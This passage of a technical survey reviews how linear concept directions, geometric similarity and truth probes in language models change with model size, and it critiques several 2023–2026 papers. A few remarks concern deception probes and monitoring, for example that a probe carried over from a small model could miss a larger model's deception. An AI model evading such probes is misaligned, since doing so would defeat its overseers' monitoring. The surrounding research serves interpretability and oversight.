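where e is the value that the measure approaches at large scale. This formula explained between 62% and 94% of the variation in the measures, while formulas based on total compute explained between 49% and 75%. Detection and separation improved mainly with parameters, and the match with human labels improved mainly with data. In an 8-billion-parameter model, three of the measures landed close to the forecasts from smaller models, and separation was better than forecast.

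The result does not cover ordinarily trained models, though the company presents it as reversing the expectation that larger models are harder to interpret. Training directly rewarded both detection and separation, and larger models usually get better at whatever training rewards. The separation score also compares the known concepts as a group with the discovered ones, so it does not measure interference between individual concepts, such as honesty and politeness.

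## How concept directions form and change with model size

Calculations of interference assume that each concept shifts activations along its own fixed direction, an assumption called the linear representation hypothesis. If it held more exactly in larger models, probes would transfer better in those models. But theories of how concept directions form predict that width has little effect, and in measurements, some signals grow with model size while others stay level or weaken.

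### The linear representation hypothesis

Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch made the hypothesis precise in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (2023). They define a concept through counterfactual pairs, meaning outputs that differ in that concept and nothing else. For gender, the pairs include "king" and "queen" or "actor" and "actress". Let u(y) be the vector for token y in the final matrix, which converts activations into token scores. The concept has a linear representation if there is a single vector g such that, for every pair (y₀, y₁),

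u(y₁) − u(y₀) = a·g, with a > 0

The direction is the same for every pair, though the length a can vary. A matching definition covers inputs. If two prompts have activations h₀ and h₁, and the second prompt makes the concept more likely without changing any concept that can vary independently of it, then h₁ − h₀ must be a positive multiple of another fixed vector, s.

The model's log-odds for y₁ over y₀ are h·(u(y₁) − u(y₀)) = a(h·g), so g works as a linear probe. Adding s to an activation makes the concept more likely without affecting independent concepts, so s works for causal interventions. In general, g and s differ. Park and colleagues relate them through the covariance of the token vectors, much as Marks and Tegmark use the covariance of activations to correct a difference-in-means probe.

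Real models satisfy these definitions only approximately, so it helps to have a score. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, use images of coloured shapes as their example. Subtracting the average activation for red circles from that for red squares gives a direction for shape, and blue images give another. The cosine of the angle between the two directions, α, is 1 if the concept is perfectly linear and 0 if the directions are at right angles. Yang and colleagues call α abstraction, and show that it controls transfer. If a probe trained on red images is tested on blue ones, its error rate is approximately

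Φ(−α·D / 2σ)

where D is the distance between the two blue averages, σ is the scatter of blue activations along the probe, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With D equal to 4σ, the error is 2% at α = 1, 16% at α = 0.5 and 50% at α = 0.

### Why training might produce linear directions

Yibo Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, offer two reasons why predicting the next token favours linear directions. They treat text as the product of hidden yes-or-no concepts. Suppose that in every context the correct log-odds of "queen" over "king" equal those of "actress" over "actor", because both depend only on the evidence about gender. A model that gets these odds right must satisfy

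h·[u(queen) − u(king)] = h·[u(actress) − u(actor)]

for every activation h. If the activations span the whole space, the two differences have to be the same vector.

Odds in real text rarely match this closely, but the other reason does not depend on matching odds. When the context fully determines a concept, the loss keeps falling as the model becomes more confident, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. In logistic regression on perfectly separable classes, gradient descent makes the weights grow indefinitely, while their direction converges to the one with the widest margin between the classes. Jiang and colleagues prove a similar result for concept directions in their simplified model. The same contexts separate "king" from "queen" and "actor" from "actress", so training pulls both differences towards the same direction.

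This argument describes where training ends up. Yang and colleagues solve the whole path, but for a simpler network with linear layers and a squared-error loss. They divide what the network learns about shape into a signal, which is the same for every colour, and a noise term, which depends on the combination of shape and colour. Let λ be the strength of either term in the activations, and let p and q be its strengths in the inputs and the training targets. Then

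dλ/dt = 2γλpq / (1 + γλ)²

where γ is a constant set by the penalty on the output weights. Early in training, λ is small and grows exponentially at a rate of 2γpq, so whichever term is stronger in the data pulls ahead. Once γλ is large, the equation is approximately dλ/dt = 2pq/(γλ). This makes λ² grow in proportion to pq·t, and λ in proportion to √(pq·t). The ratio of noise to signal in the activations therefore settles at

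r = √(νₓ·νᵧ)

where νₓ and νᵧ are the noise-to-signal ratios of the inputs and targets. The final abstraction is

α = (1 − r) / (1 + r)

For example, if the shape directions for red and blue start at right angles in the inputs (νₓ = 1) and the targets contain little noise (νᵧ = 0.04), then r = 0.2 and α = 0.67. If the targets contain no noise, α = 1. Because the exponential phase favours the signal, α can overshoot its final value and then decline.

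Neither theory predicts that a wider model will have straighter concept directions. In Jiang and colleagues' result, directions become parallel by the end of training at any sufficient width. The formula for α depends only on the data, but Yang and colleagues find that extra layers increase abstraction, so size could help because larger language models are usually deeper. However, language models also contain nonlinear steps such as ReLU, which lower abstraction in the theory, and the paper finds evidence of the same weakening in Gemma 4. The theories therefore don't settle the effect of size, which has to be measured.

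### Spelling stored with a word and spelling produced by a question

Acharya and colleagues probed 16 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, for information about spelling. If a probe can read the last letter of "cat" at the end of a question about that letter, the model may store the letter whenever it reads the word, or it may retrieve the letter because the question asks for it. To separate these explanations, the team also probed the word's own tokens in a neutral sentence, "The word 'cat' appears in this sentence," where the model has not seen a question. They tested each probe on words absent from its training set. The scores below show how far a probe's accuracy exceeds that of the best predictor that uses only surface facts, such as the word's length and which letters it contains.

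In every model, a word's first, last and most frequent letters could be read from the word's own tokens. Most of this signal (73% for the last letter and 82% for the most frequent one) came from the table of starting vectors, before any layer had run. The signal did not grow reliably with model size. Its correlation with the logarithm of parameter count was −0.16 for the first letter, −0.05 for the most frequent letter and 0.47 for the last letter (p = 0.066), so some growth remains possible for the last letter.

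The effect of the question grew with model size. Acharya and colleagues measured it as the difference in probe accuracy between the last tokens of the question and the neutral sentence. The table shows how much that difference changed for each tenfold increase in parameters.

| Property asked about | All layers | Second half of the layers | First quarter of the layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last letter | +0.126 | +0.162 | −0.014 |
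| Most frequent letter | +0.192 | +0.202 | −0.003 |
| Letter at a given position | +0.140 | +0.138 | −0.011 |
| Letter before a given letter | +0.094 | +0.091 | +0.004 |

The four trends across all layers and the four in the second half all remained significant after correction for multiple tests. There was no trend in the first quarter. The signal had a similar peak in models of every size about 10% of the way through the layers, possibly because attention copies the spelling to the neighbouring token. It rose again past the halfway point, and rose much more in large models.

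Lucky choices of layer in the deeper models did not create this trend. The team limited every model to the same 12 candidate layers, divided the words into three groups, and chose the layer for each group using accuracy on the other two. They had committed in advance to restating their results if taking the peak layer instead raised accuracy by more than 0.03 and this excess rose with depth at a correlation above 0.5. The excess was at most 0.019, and its correlation with depth ranged from −0.57 to 0.48 across tasks, mostly below zero. For comparison, a slope of 0.126 means a gain of about 0.17 between the smallest and largest models. The probes used to choose a layer had partly trained on the words they were later tested on, but an error of this size could not produce the trend.

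Large models do more than copy the stored letter forward. In Qwen3-0.6B, the last letter was harder for a linear probe to read at the end of the question than at the word itself (0.257 against 0.307 above the baseline). In Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, it was easier (0.434 against 0.344). The model might be combining information from several tokens, computing the letter again, or converting it into a form that suits the probe. Acharya and colleagues made no interventions, so they can't tell which. They did show that the signal is fairly specific to the question. When the prompt asked a different spelling question about the same word, the effect fell by about 70% for the last letter and for the letter at a given position, but by only 40% for the most frequent letter.

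A probe that reads a model's activations just before it answers can therefore improve with model size even if the model's stored knowledge barely changes. This distinction matters for monitoring when nobody asks the model about the property of interest.

### Concept hierarchies in two pairs of models

Relations between concepts show no such growth. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2026) studied chains such as Japan, Eastern Asia and Asia in five domains: locations, research topics, people, organisations and organisms. At each level of a hierarchy, the team approximated the model's computation with a linear map from the child's activation to the parent's activation at a later layer. Inverting the map gave a direction for each parent, such as "part of Asia". A child counted as correctly placed if its activation had the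 largest dot product with the right parent's direction. For locations, the team fitted the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa.

They also intervened on the activation after the prompt "Paris is part of", subtracting the direction for France and adding the one for Germany, then checked whether Germany became the more likely answer. They compared the four models only on facts that all four answered correctly. Averaging their published scores over the five domains gives the following.

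| Model | Correct parent identified | Successful interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.78 | 0.30 |

The larger model did worse in both pairs, and gaps in its knowledge cannot explain this. Sakata and colleagues suggest that the representations driving Qwen3 14B's answers may not be linear. The same pattern would appear if the method suited the smaller models better, and two pairs are too few to establish a decline with size. The result is still evidence against the general claim that larger models represent concepts more linearly.

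It also shows that a hierarchy spans many directions, since the method worked best when the maps kept about 150 to 250 dimensions. In Llama 3.1 8B, a map fitted to one domain often identified parents in another, but interventions across domains mostly failed. So the directions that influence answers about people seem to differ from those that influence answers about places.

### Claims about overall geometry

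In *The Geometry of Thought*, Anderson (2026) measures the overall shape of a model's activations rather than individual concepts, and argues that scale reorganises reasoning differently in different subjects. Anderson recorded last-layer activations while Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 70B reasoned step by step, and counted the dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variance. For legal problems, the count fell from 501 in the 8B model to 274 in the 70B model, which Anderson calls crystallization. The count stayed at 501 for mathematics and hardly changed for science (237 to 235).

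The evidence for this claim is weak. Anderson computed the dimension count at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so it describes how the models represent the problems. The value 501 also appears in three of the eight conditions, each time with the same 9.82 ratio of overall to local dimension. Different texts and models are unlikely to produce the same pair of numbers three times, so a cap somewhere in the analysis is a more likely explanation. If there was a cap, the figures are not evidence of a collapse in law or of stability in mathematics.

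Another of Anderson's measures, which does cover the reasoning, compares the displacement from the last prompt token to the last generated token across problems. For law, the average cosine with the mean displacement rose from 0.72 in the smaller model to 0.94 in the larger one. But Anderson stopped generation after 512 tokens, so unfinished answers end mid-sentence, while finished ones end in a standard format. The score could therefore have risen simply because the larger model finished more often. Anderson also reports a universal zigzag, with a cosine of about −0.4 between successive steps in every subject and at both sizes. But activations drawn independently of each other would also zigzag, with an expected cosine close to −0.5.

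*Scale Determines Whether Language Models Organize Representation Geometry for Prediction* (Xu, May 2026) examined seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and three models from other families. It tested whether distances between activations reflect the directions that the final matrix uses more than they reflect random sets of directions of the same size. In models with a width of 1,024 or less, this alignment faded in the late layers during training even as the loss kept improving, while models with a width of 2,048 or more kept it. Removing a few dominant directions from the small models restored the alignment, so those directions had hidden the structure without destroying it.

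In November 2026 Xu replaced the paper with one on a different subject, whose main text no longer makes the claim about scale. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) shows why distances between activations can mislead. If "cup" and "glass" are the two most likely next words, a tiny change in the difference between their scores can reverse the prediction, while a large change that raises both equally leaves it the same. Xu altered final activations along the 5% of directions that the final matrix amplifies least. These changes moved the token scores less than random changes of the same length, but on average they changed the predicted probabilities several times as much. This held in all ten models, from 70 million to 8 billion parameters. Comparing model sizes by distance can therefore miss differences that matter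 for prediction, and the earlier result about scale should be treated as unconfirmed.

The number of dimensions that a model's activations occupy also depends on the stage of training. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* reports that activations first collapse into few dimensions, then spread into many, then compress again, both in OLMo models of 1 to 7 billion parameters and in Pythia models of 160 million to 12 billion. If two models of different sizes are at different points in that sequence, their dimension counts will differ for reasons unrelated to size.

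*A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the broadest survey of geometry, finds only a weak effect of model size. It measures how closely the distances between a prompt's tokens resemble distances along the branches of a tree. Four points can be split into two pairs in three ways, and each split gives a sum of the distances within its two pairs. In a tree, the two largest sums are equal. The score is half the gap between those two sums, divided by the largest distance in the set, so a perfect tree scores zero. The table shows median scores at the last layer for two versions of Qwen2.5.

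| Prompts | Base model, 1.5B to 7B | Mathematics model, 1.5B to 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 0.526 to 0.549 | 0.581 to 0.600 |
| Programming problems | 0.655 to 0.676 | 0.600 to 0.694 |
| Pronoun puzzles | 0.670 to 0.648 | 0.604 to 0.644 |
| Questions inviting false answers | 0.655 to 0.604 | 0.593 to 0.624 |

Increasing the size of the base model made its activations less tree-like on mathematics and code prompts but more tree-like on the other two sets, with a pooled shift in score of −0.029. Increasing the size of the mathematics model made its activations less tree-like on all four sets, with a pooled shift of +0.035. Differences among six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters were larger, with pooled medians ranging from 0.429 to 0.633. Specialising Qwen2.5-7B for code lowered its score on programming problems by 0.238. Scores changed even more with depth, falling by 0.319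 to 0.446 between the middle and final layers of the base 7B model.

The reported scores are inconsistent with the published formula. Under that formula, the least tree-like arrangement of four points in ordinary space, such as a square, scores about 0.29, and no set of distances can score above 0.5. The reported medians run from about 0.31 to 0.996, so the calculation must have differed from the formula. Comparisons between the scores may still be valid if the same calculation was used throughout, but it is unclear what quantity they compare.

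### Circles and other features with several dimensions

Some concepts do not fit a single direction at any model size. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024) found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and the months in another. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday, and moving an activation around the circle changes the answer accordingly. GPT-2, a much smaller model, also has a circle for the days but does little better than guessing on such questions. A model can evidently have the representation before it can use it for arithmetic.

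*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) traces shapes like these to regularities in text. Suppose that how often two days of the week appear together depends only on the number of days between them, and that neighbouring days appear together most. In a table of these frequencies, each row is the previous row shifted by one place. The table's main patterns of variation are a sine wave and a cosine wave over the week, and using them as coordinates places the seven days evenly around a circle.

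With Monday at angle zero, day j has the coordinates

(cos(2πj/7), sin(2πj/7))

A probe that reads only the direction pointing at Monday sees the first coordinate.

| Days | Score along the Monday direction |
|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 |
| Tuesday, Sunday | 0.62 |
| Wednesday, Saturday | −0.22 |
| Thursday, Friday | −0.90 |

This probe can pick out Monday, but it cannot distinguish Tuesday from Sunday. Any other single direction also captures only half of the variance. Reading two perpendicular directions recovers the angle, which identifies the day.

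The circle of weekdays also does not fit the counterfactual-pair definition of a linear representation. If "one day later" were represented linearly, moving from Monday to Tuesday would shift activations in the same direction as moving from Thursday to Friday. On the circle, these two shifts are nearly opposite, with a cosine of −0.90. Adding a fixed vector therefore cannot advance every day by one, but a rotation can.

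A single-direction probe can score lower on a larger model even if that model represents the concept just as clearly, because the model may spread the concept over more dimensions. Fitting probes with one, two and more dimensions to both models would distinguish that case from a real loss of information.

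## Whether larger models arrive at the same geometry

Two models may both arrange the days of the week in a circle, but along different axes. They can still share the same geometry, meaning which inputs lie close together and which lie far apart. A much-discussed hypothesis is that these arrangements become more alike as models improve. If so, researchers could find a concept direction in a small model, where experiments take less compute, and transfer it to a large one. The evidence for this hypothesis depends heavily on the measure of similarity.

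### Comparing models without matching their axes

Correlating the distances between sentences in one model with those in another is called representational similarity analysis (RSA). Researchers usually replace the distances with their ranks first. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses dot products instead. If K₁ and K₂ hold the dot products between all pairs of activations in each model, after subtracting the mean activation, then

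CKA = ⟨K₁, K₂⟩ / (‖K₁‖ · ‖K₂‖)

where ⟨K₁, K₂⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. CKA is 1 if the two arrangements are identical apart from rotation, reflection and overall size.

Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap ignores most of the distances. For each sentence i, it takes the set N(i) of the k closest sentences in each model and averages the share that the two sets have in common:

overlap = (1/n) Σ |N₁(i) ∩ N₂(i)| / k

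These measures can disagree completely. In an invented example, sentences A, B and C are about cooking, and D is about tax law.

| Pair | Distance in model 1 | Distance in model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A–B | 4 | 6 |
| B–C | 5 | 5 |
| A–C | 6 | 4 |
| A–D | 20 | 21 |
| B–D | 21 | 20 |
| C–D | 22 | 22 |

Both models group the cooking sentences together and put the tax sentence far away. The correlation between their distances is 0.99, or 0.71 by rank. But no sentence has the same nearest neighbour in both models, so the overlap at k = 1 is zero. The nearest neighbours of A, B, C and D are B, A, B and A in model 1, and C, C, A and B in model 2.

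### The platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when some are trained on text and others on images. They expect scale to drive the convergence, because a larger network can get closer to the best representation and because fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few.

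They also prove convergence in an idealised world. Suppose a network learns to tell whether two observations a and b occurred close together. The dot product of their representations then settles, up to a constant, at

log [P(a, b) / (P(a)·P(b))]

which is positive if a and b occur together more often than chance. If every event has exactly one picture and exactly one description, these probabilities are the same for pictures as for descriptions. A vision network and a language network would therefore learn the same dot products, and so the same distances. Real captions leave out much of what a picture shows, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the proof does not cover this case.

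The evidence comes from nearest-neighbour overlap, which measures how much two models agree about which inputs are most alike. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks in a standard collection agreed more with each other. A second test compared vision models given 1,024 Wikipedia images with language models given the matching captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models. The highest overlap was only 0.16, on a scale where chance is about 0.01 and perfect agreement is 1. The trend also follows how well a model predicts text, which is related to its number of parameters but not the same.

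### How width and depth inflate similarity

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, asked how much similarity would appear by chance. They shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the images, recomputed the score, and repeated this many times. If τ is the score that only 5% of shuffles exceed, the calibrated score is

max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ))

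where s is the original score. A result no better than chance becomes 0, and perfect similarity remains 1.

Shuffling does not bring CKA down to zero. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give its expected value after shuffling as

√(D₁·D₂) / (n − 1)

where D₁ and D₂ are the effective numbers of dimensions that the activations occupy. With 1,024 pairs, two models that each occupy 50 dimensions have a chance CKA of 0.05, while two that each occupy 400 have one of 0.39. Wider models can occupy more dimensions, so they can look more alike without sharing anything, much as extra width makes random labels easier to separate. The chance level of neighbour overlap is k/(n − 1), or about 0.01 here, at any width.

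Depth inflates similarity scores, just as it inflates the score of a probe's best layer, because studies usually report the highest score over all pairs of layers. A 12-layer vision model and a 32-layer language model have 384 such pairs, and with an 80-layer language model there are 960. Gröger and colleagues therefore apply each shuffle to every layer and take the maximum again, so that τ also accounts for the search over pairs.

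Across 204 pairings of a language model with a vision model, the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 before calibration to 0.45 after. For Procrustes distance, which measures how closely a rotation can bring one set of activations onto the other, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For neighbour overlap, it stayed near 0.85. The paper concludes that inputs that are neighbours in one model are increasingly neighbours in the other, but finds little evidence that the models' overall geometry converges.

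Shi and colleagues object to how this calibration handles the maximum. The pair of layers with the highest chance score determines τ, but that may not be the pair where the models really match. If the chance score grows quickly in one layer while real similarity grows more slowly in another, calibration can remove or reverse a real trend. In the first LLaMA family, calibrating the maximum changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they fixed the layer in advance, at mid-depth or at the end, the trend kept its direction after calibration. Whether overall geometry converges therefore remains an open question.

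### Shared neighbours and shared distances

The neighbour result is also limited because ten neighbours out of 1,024 are the closest 1%, which may include little more than other captions on the same broad subject. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) still compared ten neighbours but enlarged the collection to 15 million images and captions. The overlap between one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Two language models, or two vision models, stayed much more closely aligned on the same test. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the fall to the stricter test, since the ten nearest neighbours lie much closer in a larger collection.

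Koepke and colleagues also examined the capability trend in newer language models. Alignment with vision models levelled off among models that outperformed those in the original study on reasoning and knowledge benchmarks. This is evidence against steady convergence between text and image representations, but it does not show whether language models converge with one another.

You, Jang and colleagues (2026) replied to Gröger and colleagues in September with *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* They point out that neighbour overlap and CKA differ in two ways. Neighbour overlap is local and depends only on which inputs are related, while CKA is global and depends on numerical distances. To separate these differences, they built a global measure that ignores exact distances. It counts the links that two models' minimum spanning trees share. A minimum spanning tree is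 the set of n − 1 links that connects all n inputs with the least total length. In the four-sentence example, the tree is A–B, B–C, A–D for one model and A–C, B–C, B–D for the other, so they share one link of three, B–C.

After calibration, all 204 pairings shared more links than chance, and the overlap generally increased with capability. You and colleagues then gave each shared neighbour or link a weight that depends on how well the models agree about its length:

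weight = exp(−|log d₁ − log d₂| / t)

Here d₁ and d₂ are the two distances, rescaled to be comparable, and a smaller t makes the rule stricter. At t = 0.1, a 10% difference in length reduces the weight to 0.39. A stricter rule always lowers the scores, but the upward trend with capability also flattened, for both neighbours and spanning trees. This suggests that stronger models are more alike in which inputs they group together, at both scales, but it is much less clear that they are more alike in the distances between inputs.

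The claim about global scale is weaker than it looks. A minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of the links the models shared. The other shared links, which reflect the large-scale structure, were more numerous than chance would predict but showed no established trend with model size.

### Agreement between language models

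*Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, 2026) compared 16 language models, from older text encoders and GPT-2 to recent Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. Wu and Khosla ranked all the distances between sentences once in each model, then correlated the ranks between models using only pairs in which one sentence was among the other's nearest neighbours in either model. On web text, the average correlation was about 0.10 when neighbourhoods covered 0.5% of the sentences, about 0.31 at 20%, and about 0.53 over all pairs.

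The rank correlation also drops in the four-sentence example, from 0.71 over all six pairs to −1 over the three cooking pairs. Some drop would occur even if the models differed only by random noise, because the distances between nearby sentences are similar and a little noise can reorder them. The figures compare neighbourhoods of different sizes in the same models and, as Wu and Khosla note, do not show whether either kind of agreement grows with model size. They therefore do not conflict with the trend that Gröger and colleagues found.

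Low agreement at short range could matter for monitoring. A deception probe may have to separate a lie from a true statement on the same subject, while overall similarity mostly reflects differences between subjects. But geometric closeness is not the same as closeness in meaning. Wu and Khosla found an average correlation of 0.50 among sentences with the same meaning in different words, about the same as the 0.48 for sentences with different meanings.

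Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) test the effect of size more directly in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*. They measured how the activation for a word shifts when the prompt draws attention to, say, its category or the feelings it evokes. Using about 1,000 words, they compared these shifts in Qwen2.5-32B with those in other base models. The similarity of the shifts, measured by calibrated CKA, correlated at 0.78 with a model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but at only 0.31 with its size, which was not statistically significant. A measure of whether the shifts span the same directions correlated at 0.81 with MMLU and 0.67 with size, both significant. Capability therefore predicts agreement better than parameter count does, though Hu and colleagues cannot separate capability from the quality of the training data. The comparison also includes five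 smaller Qwen2.5 models, which probably share much of their training with the 32B model.

### Shared predictions

Distances between activations have a more basic weakness. If a designer multiplies every activation at one layer by an invertible matrix and adjusts the next layer to undo it, the model's output stays the same while the distances change. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, avoids this problem by comparing predictions. If p and q are a model's next-token probabilities after two different contexts, the Fisher–Rao distance between them is

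2 arccos(Σ √(pᵢqᵢ))

The distance between two predictions is zero when they are identical and largest when they have no token in common. Across ten models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters, including some that are not transformers, the average rank correlation between these distances was 0.88. For activations, the correlation was 0.62 in the middle layer and 0.61 in the last.

Picozzi also compared Pythia models' completions of 512 sentences with people's. The mean squared distance in meaning between the two fell from about 0.34 at 70 million parameters to 0.30 at 2.8 billion. In separate data from five stories, distances to human answers also fell with size across six Pythia models. Because all Pythia models were trained on the same text, differences in training data cannot explain the trend.

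Some of this convergence follows from better prediction alone. Two models that both come close to the true probabilities of the next word must also make similar predictions, and Picozzi proves a bound of this kind. Their internal activations could still differ, so the bound does not show that a probe for one model would work on another.

### Carrying a direction from one model to another

To carry a probe from a small model to a large one, researchers first run both models on the same ordinary text, with no concept labels, and fit a linear map from the large model's activations to the small model's:

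h_small ≈ M·h_large + c

Substituting this into the small model's probe w gives

w·h_small ≈ (Mᵀw)·h_large + w·c

so Mᵀw is the probe for the large model, and the constant only moves the threshold. A direction for causal interventions needs a map fitted the other way, because researchers add it to the large model's activations. If the two geometries matched up to a rotation, the reverse map would simply be Mᵀ and both methods would give the same direction. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports an approximate match of this kind between language and vision models, though only for the directions that make each word or image class a more likely output.

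Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested both on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, using directions for truthfulness and sentiment. Probes carried over from another model kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probe. If the target's own probe scored 0.97, a carried probe that kept 85% would score 0.90. Carried difference-in-means directions kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect of the target's own direction, and did worse than the carried probes in 11 of 12 cases.

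These probes worked even though the maps explained only 13% to 47% of the variance in activations on the test texts. Two models can therefore differ in most of their geometry and still share a usable direction for one concept, so similarity scores do not reliably predict whether a particular probe will transfer. Picozzi found similarly good transfer for a probe that sorts text into eight categories of meaning. Its accuracy was 66% across models, compared with 72% within a model and 12.5% by chance.

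Most tests of transfer from small models to large ones have involved interventions. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) transferred directions from the 1B and 3B Llama 3 models to the 8B model, where most had effects similar to the originals'. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), directions that change the language of a response transferred from Gemma 2 2B to 9B well for some languages and poorly for others. *VERS* (2026), which covers the widest range of sizes, found that a direction from Qwen3 1.7B shortened the reasoning of larger Qwen3 models and reduced their expressions of doubt at every size tested, up to 235 billion parameters. The paper tuned the strength of the intervention separately for each model, so the results do not show whether transfer gets easier as the target model grows.

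Translating a large model's activations into a small model's space also loses anything that has no counterpart there. *VERS* includes a tool, trained on the 1.7B model, that turns activations into written explanations and then rebuilds the activations from the text. The rebuilt activations preserved 63% of the variance on the 1.7B model but only 33% to 39% on the 8B and 30B models, and the explanations contained little that was specific to the larger models. A probe carried over from the small model could similarly miss deception if the large model represents it in ways that the small model does not.

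## Truth directions

The best-known claim that a safety-relevant concept becomes more structured with scale is about truth. Marks and Tegmark experimented on LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and concluded that larger models represent truth more abstractly, along a direction that applies to statements on different topics and in different forms. They use "truth" to mean only whether a factual statement is correct. This is separate from whether a model is lying, meaning that its output contradicts what it represents as true.

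### The statements and the token to read

Marks and Tegmark wanted statements simple enough that a probe would rarely fail because the model didn't know the facts. Most statements follow a template, as in "The city of Baghdad is in China" (false). Other sets translate Spanish words into English or compare two numbers between fifty-one and ninety-nine. Further sets insert "not" or join two statements about cities with "and" or "or". In the city set, each country appears about as often in false statements as in true ones, so a probe cannot succeed by learning that sentences ending in "China" are usually true.

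To decide which token to read, Marks and Tegmark gave the models a prompt ending "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:" and replaced its activations, one token and layer at a time, with those from the same prompt about Toronto. In the 13B model, the answer moved towards "TRUE" when they replaced activations at the city's name, the end of the statement, or the end of the prompt. The activations at the end of the statement probably summarise it, so Marks and Tegmark used those at its full stop. The 70B model showed the same pattern for cities but not for Spanish translations, so this position may not suit all sizes equally well.

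The full stop also keeps the probe from reading the answer token directly. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, studied pairs such as "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet." Without the full stop, the last token is the answer, and a probe can exploit the difference between "star" and "planet". Removing the full stop reduced the average advantage of a full linear probe over a single direction from 0.094 to 0.016 in AUROC. Truth then looked one-dimensional in every model only because the answer's identity takes up a single direction.

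### Opposite directions at 13B and a common one at 70B

Marks and Tegmark plotted the activations for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements along the two directions in which they vary most. In the 7B model, statements cluster by surface wording, such as whether they contain "eighty". In the 13B model, true statements separate from false ones within each set, but in opposite directions for the two sets. In the 70B model, true and false statements in both sets separate along a common direction.

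Two overlapping features could produce this pattern. Let T be the shift in activations between false and true statements, and S the shift between statements whose first number is smaller and those whose first number is greater. A "larger than" statement is true when the first number is greater, and a "smaller than" statement is true when it is not. The directions from false to true are therefore

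larger than: T + S

smaller than: T − S

If T and S are at right angles, the cosine between these two directions is

(|T|² − |S|²) / (|T|² + |S|²)

The following invented models differ only in the lengths of T and S.

| Length of T | Length of S | Distance between true and false within each set | Cosine between the two directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3.2 | −0.8 |
| 2.2 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 3.2 | 0.8 |

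With the same amount of noise, a probe trained and tested on one set would score equally well in all three models. On the other set, it would get most answers wrong in the first model, score at chance in the second and get most right in the third. Marks and Tegmark therefore describe a change in which feature dominates, rather than a rise in a probe's score, and only testing a probe on a set it wasn't trained on reveals that change.

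Such a test gives a less clear result than the plots. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares the published accuracies with those of classifiers that use only the wording. When trained on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" statements, the difference-in-means probe scored 0.07 at 13B and 0.55 at 70B. The wording-only classifier scored 0.00, because two numbers that make a "larger than" statement true make a "smaller than" statement false when they appear in the same order. The 13B probe scored nearly as low, so it was probably detecting the order of the numbers. The 70B probe no longer reverses the answers, but 0.55 is close to chance. The plots show that the larger model has a common direction, but training a probe on only one of the two sets does not recover it.

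### Transfer and interventions

Probes trained on both sets of number statements transferred much better. Their accuracy on Spanish translations exceeded 95% at both 13B and 70B with every probing method Marks and Tegmark used. Wording cannot explain this, since the wording-only classifier scored 49%. The difference-in-means probe scored 97% at both sizes, so its transfer to Spanish did not improve beyond 13B. Averaged over all the test sets, however, probes transferred better in larger models.

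For the causal interventions, Marks and Tegmark showed the model a Spanish translation, asked whether it was true, and added or subtracted the probe's direction at the end of the statement. Let D be the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". The effect of pushing false statements towards true is

(D after the push − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

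An effect of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the model labels false statements true as confidently as it does true ones. The formula for shifting true statements toward false is analogous. Each cell below gives the false-to-true effect first and the true-to-false effect second.

| Training statements | Method | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and negated cities | Logistic regression | 0.33, 0.52 | 0.61, 1.00 |
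| Cities and negated cities | Difference in means | 0.85, 0.97 | 0.81, 0.95 |
| Larger than and smaller than | Logistic regression | 0.07, 0.13 | 0.54, 1.02 |
| Larger than and smaller than | Difference in means | 0.26, 0.53 | 0.66, 1.03 |
| Probable and improbable text | Difference in means | 0.70, 0.54 | 0.68, 0.27 |

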